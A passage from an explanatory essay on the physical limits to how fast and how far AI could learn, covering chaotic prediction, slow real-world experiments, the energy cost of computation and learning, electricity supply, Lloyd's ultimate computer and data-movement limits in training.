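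Heninger has used pinball as an example. For this calculation, the ball is a point that bounces between round bumpers with a radius of 5 centimetres, set 10 centimetres apart. If the ball arrives a small distance *d* to one side of its expected path, it hits a part of the curved bumper that faces a slightly different way. For a nearly head-on hit, this turns the ball's new path by 2*d*/5 radians, with *d* in centimetres. Over the next 10 centimetres the ball drifts by a further 4*d*, so it reaches the next bumper 5*d* off course.

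The error therefore grows fivefold with every bounce. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres,

or 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of a real pinball. Soon nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it. A machine a billion times more intelligent than the player would face the same limit.

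Weather forecasts have nonetheless improved at a steady pace for decades. Heninger and Johnson suspect this is because computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day has become exponentially harder to forecast.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the whole brain also amplifies tiny uncertainties, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict what a person will do, and people would be harder to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows whether the brain does this.

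### Control, shelter and averages

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, which wipes out the error, and then aim again, so they don't have to predict 12 bounces. Someone who can watch a chaotic system and keep correcting it needs to predict only a short way ahead. With errors growing fivefold per bounce, a controller needs at least log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of new information about the ball's position at each bounce, which even a cheap camera can provide. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system close to a chosen path.

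This is a serious objection to the argument about manipulation. A manipulator doesn't need to know what someone will do in six weeks if it can talk to him every day and adjust to his answers. But control requires a way of acting on the system, and nobody has one for the atmosphere.

A capable agent can also prepare so that the unpredictable part matters less. A farmer with a greenhouse doesn't need to know whether it will hail on the 20th, and a shipping company can choose a schedule that works in most kinds of weather. Such precautions take resources, and they work only against dangers that someone has thought of.

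Averages can often be predicted further ahead than details. No one can forecast the temperature in Chicago at noon on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that forecasts for the coming weeks and months get their skill from shifts in the odds of, for example, an unusually wet season. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ignore unpredictable details. It beat the leading physics-based system on several measures when forecasting five to six weeks ahead.

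Learning the averages is also difficult. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, drifted away from realistic weather or stopped reproducing the seasons. Heninger and Johnson add that averages aren't always predictable even in principle, because in some chaotic systems they change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

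Chaos therefore limits some predictions but leaves plenty to learn. An agent that can't forecast a particular storm can still learn how often storms come, how to build for them, and how to notice one early.

### Waiting for the world's answer

Many questions have predictable answers that nobody can get quickly. If doctors want to know whether a drug helps people survive for ten years, they can give it to half of a group of patients and count the survivors in each half ten years later. A superintelligence could design the drug in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait ten years for the result.

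Larger trials help only up to a point. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a quarter among patients who would otherwise die at a rate of 2% a year. A trial needs about 500 deaths to detect this effect reliably, which takes about three years with 10,000 patients and less than four months with 100,000. But the larger trial shows only what the drug does in those four months. If the drug starts to damage the liver after six years, a trial can't reveal that in its first year, however many patients it has.

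An early marker can shorten the wait for results. Since the late 1990s, regulators have judged HIV drugs by the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes within weeks, rather than by how many patients die.

Choosing treatments by a misleading marker can kill patients. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. A trial published in 1991 tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on about 1,500 patients. The drugs improved the marker by suppressing the irregular heartbeats, but over an average of ten months, 63 patients who took them died, compared with 26 who took a placebo.

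Somebody has to compare a marker with the final outcome to find out whether it is reliable, which means waiting for that outcome at least once. Old medical records can sometimes remove the need to wait, and a superintelligence could search them far more thoroughly than people have. A simulation of the body might also replace a trial, but researchers would need to check it against real patients before relying on it for a new kind of drug.

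Waiting limits how quickly a learner gets each answer more than how many answers it gets. With enough patients, it could run a thousand ten-year trials at once and get a thousand answers in ten years. But if each trial depends on the result of the last, it can complete only ten in a century, no matter how fast it thinks. This kind of learning can go on indefinitely, but extra intelligence can speed it up only by finding ways to skip steps.

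### Can thinking replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2008 story "That Alien Message" that a fast and clever mind would need far fewer experiments than people suppose. In the story, humanity receives a few pictures from another universe, with long waits between them. Generations of scientists study each picture and work out the other universe's physics from very little data. The senders, who think far more slowly, don't realize how much they have revealed. Yudkowsky argues that people could be in the senders' position with a superintelligence. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

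A small amount of data might contain enough information for a learner to work out the basic laws of physics. A webcam frame can contain millions of bits, while those laws have short descriptions, and an ideal learner would need little more data than the length of the description. Scientists have also been slow to use data they already had. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but nobody explained why until Einstein did in 1915. A better thinker might have found the explanation decades earlier without new experiments.

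However, considering a theory is much easier than knowing it is true. For an apple that falls one metre, Einstein's corrections to Newton are roughly a billionth of the distance, or one nanometre. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, which is a million times too coarse to tell the theories apart. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he doesn't claim that the machine would consider general relativity the most likely theory. But a superintelligence would need a different observation to choose between theories that make the same predictions for everything it has seen. Astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test whether the Sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted.

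Laws of physics also suit Yudkowsky's argument unusually well, because they are short and apply everywhere. The side effects of a new drug, by contrast, depend on thousands of details of human biology that no picture of an apple contains.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) responds to forecasts such as Ajeya Cotra's that superhuman AI might, within a year or two, invent spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI will become vastly more capable soon after it automates AI research, but argues that forecasters have thought much harder about how capable AI will become than about how difficult particular technologies are to build.

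Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long the work would take. Estimates like this have sometimes been right. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that the record might look much worse with failed attempts included. Such calculations are also better at showing that something is possible than at predicting when it will happen.

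To apply the method to the ten-year drug trial, suppose that developing the drug takes four years of thinking, recruiting the patients takes one year, and following them takes ten, for a total of 15 years. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, the four years shrink to a day and a half, but the project still takes 11 years. If a reliable marker also gave an answer after six months of following patients, the project would take a year and a half. The marker would save nine and a half years, more than twice the four years saved by faster thinking.

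Not all physical work is so slow. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's estimate that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double a simple solar power system in weeks. "That Alien Message" gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would need as many experiments as people do. It doesn't estimate how many it would still need or how long each would take, and both will be very different for a solar panel and a heart drug.

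## The energy a learning machine must spend

The Landauer limit is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. At that limit, the search for an AES key would use the Sun's whole output for 10²² years. The limit also applies to learning, but today's machines use so much more energy than this minimum that chip efficiency and electricity supply restrict them much sooner.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

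Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the limit in 1961. A simple way to derive it is to imagine a memory that stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. To erase the bit, a machine has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. It can do this by slowly pushing a piston in from the right to the middle.

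The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. A single molecule in a volume *V* at temperature *T* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks to half gives

work = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2.

The temperature stays the same, so the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, and all the work has gone into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is

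1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The minimum heat for erasing a bit applies to every device, however well designed. Erasure reduces the memory's possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which takes *kT* ln 2 of heat. A few philosophers of physics, including John Norton, think such arguments are circular, but most physicists accept the result, and experiments agree with it. In 2016 a group flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the minimum.

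Only very slow erasure gets close to the limit. In 2020 Karel Proesmans and colleagues showed that erasing a bit in half the time doubles the extra work above the minimum. Cooling the computer doesn't help much. The limit is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300, but an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin into a room at 300, so the total work is the same.

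### The cost of learning one bit

A learner stores what it learns in some physical memory, so thermodynamics applies to that too. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, worked out the cost for a single artificial neuron that learns to answer yes or no to a fixed set of inputs. Heat constantly jostles its weights, and training pushes them towards values that give the right answers. They proved that

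bits learned ≤ (Δ*S* + *Q*/*T*) / (*k* ln 2)

where *Q* is the heat that the weights release during training and Δ*S* is the rise in their entropy.

The simplest example has one weight and one label to learn. Training pushes the weight up if the label is yes and down if it is no. If a sudden push releases 50 units of heat, the same push releases 9 units when spread over ten times the weight's natural settling time, and 1 unit when spread over a hundred times the settling time. If training is slow enough, the heat falls almost to zero.

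The neuron can learn a bit without releasing heat because its weight starts in a known state, near zero, and ends up either high or low. This change from one known state to two possible states is the rise in entropy in the formula. Clearing the weight so it can learn again takes at least the Landauer limit in energy.

The proof holds for any number of weights and examples, but only for a single layer of weights and for learning rules without feedback. A learner also might not reach the limit that the proof gives. Goldt and Seifert tested Hebbian learning, a rule based on how brain cells strengthen their connections, with many weights and many examples, and it stayed below the limit even when training was infinitely slow.

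In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) extend this from what a learner knows about its training data to what it knows about the world. The extension follows because a learner that finds out about the world only through data can't know more about the world than it learned from the data. They propose rating learners by the bits of structure they acquire per joule. If a learner reuses its memory, so that its entropy is the same after each round of learning as before, Δ*S* is zero and it can't acquire more than 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

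The condition about reusing memory is essential, as they show with a counterexample. A learner supplied with a million blank bits can copy a million bits from its surroundings using steps that lose no information, and so release arbitrarily little heat. Whoever blanked the memory has already spent the energy. A learner that went on for ever would need either an endless supply of blank memory or a way to clear the memory it had.

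Takahashi and Hayashi also compare two real language models from the same family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 2.98 bits per token to encode a test text and the smaller one 3.44, so the larger one uses about 450 million fewer bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which works out to 0.1 bits saved per extra joule. This result depends on the length of the test text, which was chosen arbitrarily, and so does the apparent shortfall of more than 21 orders of magnitude. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule.

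A more meaningful comparison starts from how much a model can store. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a trillion-parameter model holds 3.6 trillion bits. Writing them over old contents at the Landauer limit takes

3.6 × 10¹² × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻⁸ joules,

about enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre. Thermodynamics therefore puts almost no restriction on how much a machine can learn. What uses the energy is the calculation needed to work out which bits to store.

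### The energy in one training run

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 25 times as much computation as outsiders estimate for GPT-4. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says chips can do about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate the run needs 5 × 10¹³ joules, or 14 gigawatt-hours. Forethought also estimates the maximum efficiency of a computer that erases bits at the Landauer limit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, giving 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. The same run would then take about 5 kilowatt-hours, as much as an oven uses in two hours.

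Real runs use much more than 14 gigawatt-hours. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* reports that leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed. At that speed, an H100 drawing full power would average 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, close to the 2.5 × 10¹¹ that Takahashi and Hayashi assume.

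| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Energy for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and Hayashi's assumption for real training | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 560 gigawatt-hours |
| H100 at its peak, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10¹² | 100 gigawatt-hours |
| Forethought's figure for present chips | 10¹³ | 14 gigawatt-hours |
| Forethought's limit for computers that erase bits | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 kilowatt-hours |

The human brain shows that learning can take far less energy than this. It runs on about 20 watts, so by the age of 30 it has used a little over 5 megawatt-hours, less than a two-thousandth of even the 14 gigawatt-hours. The comparison is inexact, because a brain doesn't hold as many facts as a language model and it starts with what evolution gave it. But it still gives a reason, independent of any theoretical limit, to believe that machines could become much more efficient.

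### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer doesn't have to erase them. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, its inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. A gate that passes on its inputs along with the answer loses no information and can, in principle, run without releasing heat.

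The saved inputs pile up, however, and clearing them would release all the heat that the machine had avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a solution. The machine runs the calculation forwards while keeping a record of every step, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards. This turns the record into blank memory again without erasing anything. Only the answer remains, and it is tiny compared with the record.

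This roughly doubles the number of steps. For the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at ten bits per operation, the record would fill about 600 trillion one-terabyte drives. Bennett later found a way to use less memory by taking more time. The machine divides the calculation into segments, saves its state at a few checkpoints, and repeatedly undoes and redoes earlier segments to clear the checkpoints it no longer needs. In the simplest version, doubling the number of segments takes one more checkpoint and three times the work. A million segments need only 21 checkpoints, but about 3,300 times as much calculation as running straight through.

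Reversible hardware also has to run slowly to save energy. An ordinary chip turns the energy stored in its transistors and wires into heat each time they switch. A reversible circuit recovers most of that energy by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. Running ten times slower cuts the loss per operation to about a tenth, but a company would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. Correcting errors also erases information, so any machine that makes errors must give off some heat.

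Bennett's result weakens attempts to set a minimum energy for intelligence itself. Perrier (2025) derives such a minimum in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* by assuming that intelligence goes together with irreversible computation, but concedes that it is unclear how generally this assumption holds. There is little reason to think it holds in general, since a reversible machine can do the same calculation.

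Reversible hardware is at an early stage. Vaire Computing, a start-up, built a test chip in 2025 to recover some of the energy from an arithmetic circuit. The chips that train leading models in 2026 recover none. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to substantially redesign the devices and synchronize their signals.

### How much better present chips can get

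Ho and colleagues studied how efficient an ordinary chip could become if engineers kept improving the current technology. They considered the energy used to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy lost when current leaks through idle transistors. They found that leakage was negligible.

A transistor can't work at the Landauer limit, because random heat would keep flipping its bit. A reliable transistor needs roughly 10 to 350 times as much energy per switch. Even the simplest circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation, and the control circuits around it can raise this to 3,000. Wires lose energy in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that loss 49-fold, but at very low voltages transistors no longer turn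 on and off cleanly.

Combining the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate could be off by about a factor of five in either direction. Chip efficiency has been doubling roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold improvement would take 21 years.

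At this limit, electricity for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $50,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years at $3,000. If chips became very cheap, though, electricity would set a minimum price for computing that better chip factories couldn't lower.

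Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI thinks physical constraints will stop progress much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that debates about superintelligence neglect the physical reality of computation. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a main part of his case is the energy needed to move data between memory and processor. Ho and colleagues collected figures showing that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes about 80. A processor that fetched a new number for every operation would use more than 500 times as much energy on fetching as on arithmetic. Engineers avoid this by using each fetched number many times, which works better for some calculations than for others.

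Other evidence supports him on the chips themselves. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that newer chips have generally become faster by using more energy and costing more, unlike the processors of the late twentieth century. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 graphics chips to forecast that they would stop getting faster between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't shrink any further. The forecast uses data only up to 2021 and concerns the speed of a single chip of the present kind. Companies can get around that limit by connecting more chips.

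Dan Fu of Together AI and the University of California, San Diego, replied that companies waste most of their chips' capacity. He points out that chips, which reach 20% of their peak in training, often reach less than 10% when they run finished models for users. He is right that this leaves room for improvement, but companies can make that improvement only once. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, better hardware and higher spending together multiply available compute by 3.75 a year, so a fivefold gain equals about 15 months of growth.

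Dettmers makes a good case that chips will improve more slowly, but that doesn't mean learning will stop soon. Better chips are only one way to get more effective compute. Better software gets more out of existing chips, and a company that can't get better chips can still buy more of the current ones if it has the electricity to run them.

### The supply of electricity

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. At Takahashi and Hayashi's efficiency, the training run would need 560 gigawatt-hours, which Colossus 2 could draw in 25 days. Grid operators can take years to connect a customer of this size, so xAI has installed its own gas turbines near Memphis.

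Electricity will restrict growth long before the Landauer limit does. If compute grows 3.75-fold each year and chips become 1.3 times as efficient, AI's power use must grow 2.9-fold each year. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. A data centre that started at 946 megawatts and grew at this rate would need all of it in less than eight years. Growth therefore has to slow within that time, unless chips improve much faster than they have so far or the world builds power stations faster than it ever has.

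### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Forethought estimates how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits, leaving aside laws, money and other human obstacles. It describes the work as a rough note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 |
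| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 14 |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy.

The chip figure of 6 orders of magnitude is the gap between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Two of those orders come from Ho and colleagues' limit for present technology. The rest depend on an 8-bit multiplication erasing as few as ten bits, which is possible only if nearly all of its intermediate steps are reversible. By Ho and colleagues' rule that circuits grow with the square of the number of bits, an ordinary 8-bit multiplier would switch at least 120 transistors. That reduces the gain by one order of magnitude, and making the bits reliable reduces it by at least one more. So 6 is too high for a machine that computes in the ordinary way, though a fully reversible one could exceed it.

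To estimate the number of chips, Forethought starts with AI's share of the world's electricity, which it put at 0.1% to 0.3% in early 2025. It assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Even if that means only 3,000 times today's electricity, solar panels of ordinary efficiency would have to cover about half the planet, oceans included. Using the Sun's whole output would take a Dyson sphere, a vast swarm of collectors around the Sun. Epoch AI cites the Dyson sphere as an example of a technology whose difficulty forecasters should consider more carefully. Both projects are physically possible, but only the hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity could happen without construction on the scale of a planet or the solar system.

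Of the figures for Earth, the one for software is the largest and the least certain. Forethought estimates that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in a lifetime, and assumed in March 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If GPT-6 performed as well as a person, human learning would be five orders of magnitude more efficient. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, whose work Forethought cites, estimate that software could beat the brain by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution shaped the brain without foresight. Together these give 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the middle of that range.

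Every step of this estimate is uncertain. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, so the answer could be two orders of magnitude higher or lower. The figure for GPT-6 was a guess made before the model existed. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy Colossus 2 for about four months at Forethought's peak efficiency and 20 months at a fifth of that efficiency, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably used much less. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were as capable as a person, the gap with the brain would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5. It is hard to say what "as capable" would mean, though, because GPT-6 Astra is far better than nearly everyone at mathematics and worse than most people at some other things.

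The last 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are even harder to believe. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a brain performs in about 100 seconds by Forethought's own figure for a lifetime. The estimate therefore implies that ideal software could learn what an adult knows with that much computation. The low end of the range is the equivalent of 28 hours of a brain's computation, and the high end is the equivalent of a tenth of a second.

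No law of physics rules this out. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits, and 10¹⁷ FLOP would allow a hundred million operations for each. But the reasons for expecting such software are based on the brain's faults, and fixing one fault may leave less to gain from fixing the next. Better teaching material, for example, would help a learner less if its algorithm already made good use of poor material. The estimate multiplies the gains together, which is correct only if they are independent.

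A more cautious estimate would allow 7 orders of magnitude of growth, with 3 from software, 2 from chips and 2 from electricity. Effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year. At that pace, it would reach the cautious limit in seven years and Forethought's limit of 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years, though AI that improves its own software might speed this up. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by roughly 14 points for each order of magnitude. If that continued, which is uncertain, 7 orders of magnitude would add about 100 points and 23 would add about 320. For comparison, the best models gained 25 points between December 2024 and September 2026.

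On either estimate, machines could become far more capable than today's before effective compute stops growing. Learning could still continue after that, because a computer with a fixed power supply does more total calculation the longer it runs. But once its efficiency stops improving, each tenfold increase in that total takes ten times as long as the one before, which again gives the curve log *t*.

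## The fastest and longest-running computer physics allows

Physics limits how many calculations a computer with a fixed power supply can do each second, and the computer can run only as long as its energy lasts. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop. He used the constants of nature and assumed nothing about how anyone would build it.

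### Energy and speed

A computer calculates by changing from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this change takes at least

*t* = *h* / 4*E*

where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

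The simplest case shows where the formula comes from. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of states with different energies. Each part behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate equal to its energy divided by *h*. Suppose a bit combines equal parts of a state with no energy, whose hand stands still, and a state with energy 2*E*, so that the average is *E*. The bit has flipped when the two hands point in opposite directions. The moving hand makes 2*E*/*h* turns a second, so the half turn takes *h*/4*E*. Parts with more energy would turn faster, but they would have to make up a smaller share of the combination to keep the average at *E*. Margolus and Levitin proved that no combination with the same average energy flips the bit faster.

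One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ flips a second. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so Lloyd's computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long series of different states, instead of flipping back and forth, can go only half as fast. Splitting the energy among more parts doesn't help, because each of a thousand parts would get a thousandth of the energy and run a thousand times more slowly. Random noise lowers the speed further. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system with noise spread over all its possible states can never quite reach the limit.

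A computer's maximum speed depends on how much energy it contains. Flipping a bit doesn't have to turn any of that energy into heat, but the Landauer limit means that erasing one does.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His formula, *mc*²/*h*, gives 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives a better-justified limit of about the same size.

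### Entropy and memory

A system's entropy measures how many states it can be in, so its maximum entropy limits how much information it can store. Lloyd estimated this maximum by assuming that all the energy in his one-kilogram computer had turned into radiation inside its one-litre volume. He got 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, with the radiation at 590 million kelvin.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had already found an upper limit for any object in 1981:

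bits ≤ 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

where *R* is the object's radius, *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is *h*/2π. For a one-litre sphere with a kilogram's energy, the Bekenstein bound allows 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, nearly a hundred billion times Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole is known to reach the bound. If someone squeezed the kilogram into a black hole, it would be 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across and would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes. It could perform as many operations a second as the one-litre computer, but it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether a black hole can run a program at all.

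Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and weighs a kilogram or two with its board. Lloyd counts much smaller operations, such as flipping one bit, so each H100 operation counts as ten thousand of these in the table.

| | Operations a second | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
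| Lloyd's one-litre computer | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| One-kilogram black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, which hardly affects a gap of almost 32 orders of magnitude. If speed doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 210 years. Some problems would take too long even for Lloyd's computer. If it tried AES keys one by one, using a single operation for each, it would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find a 256-bit key.

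### Why the computer is a bound and not a design

To reach these figures, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain one in a litre or program it. Ordinary computers leave almost all their energy in the mass of their atoms. They also use billions of electrons to store each bit, which makes them slow by Lloyd's standard but reliable.

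Lloyd's computer would also need to correct its errors, which produces heat. The heat can leave only through the surface, so the computer would overheat if more than about one in ten billion operations went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. At that power it would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond, so it would need new energy supplied at the same rate.

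A computer made of ordinary matter is less far-fetched. Small quantum computers already store one bit in one atom and flip it as fast as the applied energy allows. A kilogram of matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and Lloyd estimates that their natural electromagnetic interactions could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But controlling 10²⁵ atoms is very different from controlling a few. Reading one bit from each nucleus through a single channel at a trillion bits a second would take over 300,000 years.

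Lloyd's calculation rules out anything faster than his computer, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will come close to it. A chip 20 orders of magnitude slower would still be about 500 billion times faster than an H100.

### A bigger machine takes longer to consult itself

A signal travelling at the speed of light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres. In that time, every bit in Lloyd's computer could flip about eight billion times. Most of its parts would therefore have to work without up-to-date information from the others. The delay grows with the size of the machine.

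| Machine | Width | Time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's computer | 10 centimetres | 0.33 nanoseconds |
| Large data centre | 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds |
| Computer the size of the Earth | 12,700 kilometres | 42 milliseconds |
| Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit | 300 million kilometres | 17 minutes |

A processor that ticks two billion times a second ticks almost 7,000 times while a signal crosses the data centre. Two computers on opposite sides of a Dyson sphere could exchange a question and an answer only 43 times a day.

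A larger machine can hold more knowledge and work on more problems at once. But if each step in a long chain of reasoning depends on information from the whole machine, a smaller machine would finish the chain sooner. A superintelligence that kept growing would therefore have to do more and more of its thinking in parts that rarely communicate with each other.

### Delays in training today's models

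Moving data already limits training speed at the scale of a data centre. At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate adjustments to the parameters, and the next step can't start until the adjustments have reached every chip that needs them. Adding chips shortens the calculation in each step but not the wait for data. Extra chips can be used to process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, known as the critical batch size, adding text to a batch barely improves the adjustments.

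*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month training run could become with H100 chips and current methods. Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data. At about 10³¹ FLOP, the run reaches a "latency wall", where the training steps can't follow each other quickly enough to finish in three months, however many chips it uses.

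A rough calculation shows why the wall is near there. By DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³¹ FLOP would train about 290 trillion parameters on 5,800 trillion tokens. With four million tokens in a batch, the run needs around 1.4 billion steps, so finishing in three months allows 5.4 milliseconds per step. If the model has 200 layers, each step must pass through all of them and back, which leaves about 13 microseconds per layer in each direction, and chips can take about that long just to exchange results.

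A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use 20 times as much compute as one of 5 × 10²⁶, and a run of 10³¹ would use 20,000 times as much. If hardware and spending keep multiplying compute by 3.75 a year, companies would get from the 5 × 10²⁶ run to 10²⁸ in a little over two years and to 10³¹ in about seven and a half. They might run out of text first, because 5,800 trillion tokens is more than 14 times the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

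The more recent *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of AI infrastructure, also finds that moving data can slow a machine down. Reading text from storage hardly matters, since one server training on text needs less than a megabyte a second. The network between the chips matters much more, because its layout may not provide enough capacity when many chips exchange results at once.

Unlike the speed of light, the latency wall can move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that new hardware and new ways of dividing up the work could push it back. Models with fewer, wider layers would need fewer exchanges in a row, and methods that used larger batches well would need fewer steps. A company could also train for longer, since a two-year run has time for eight times as many steps as a three-month one.

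### Finite memory and endless time

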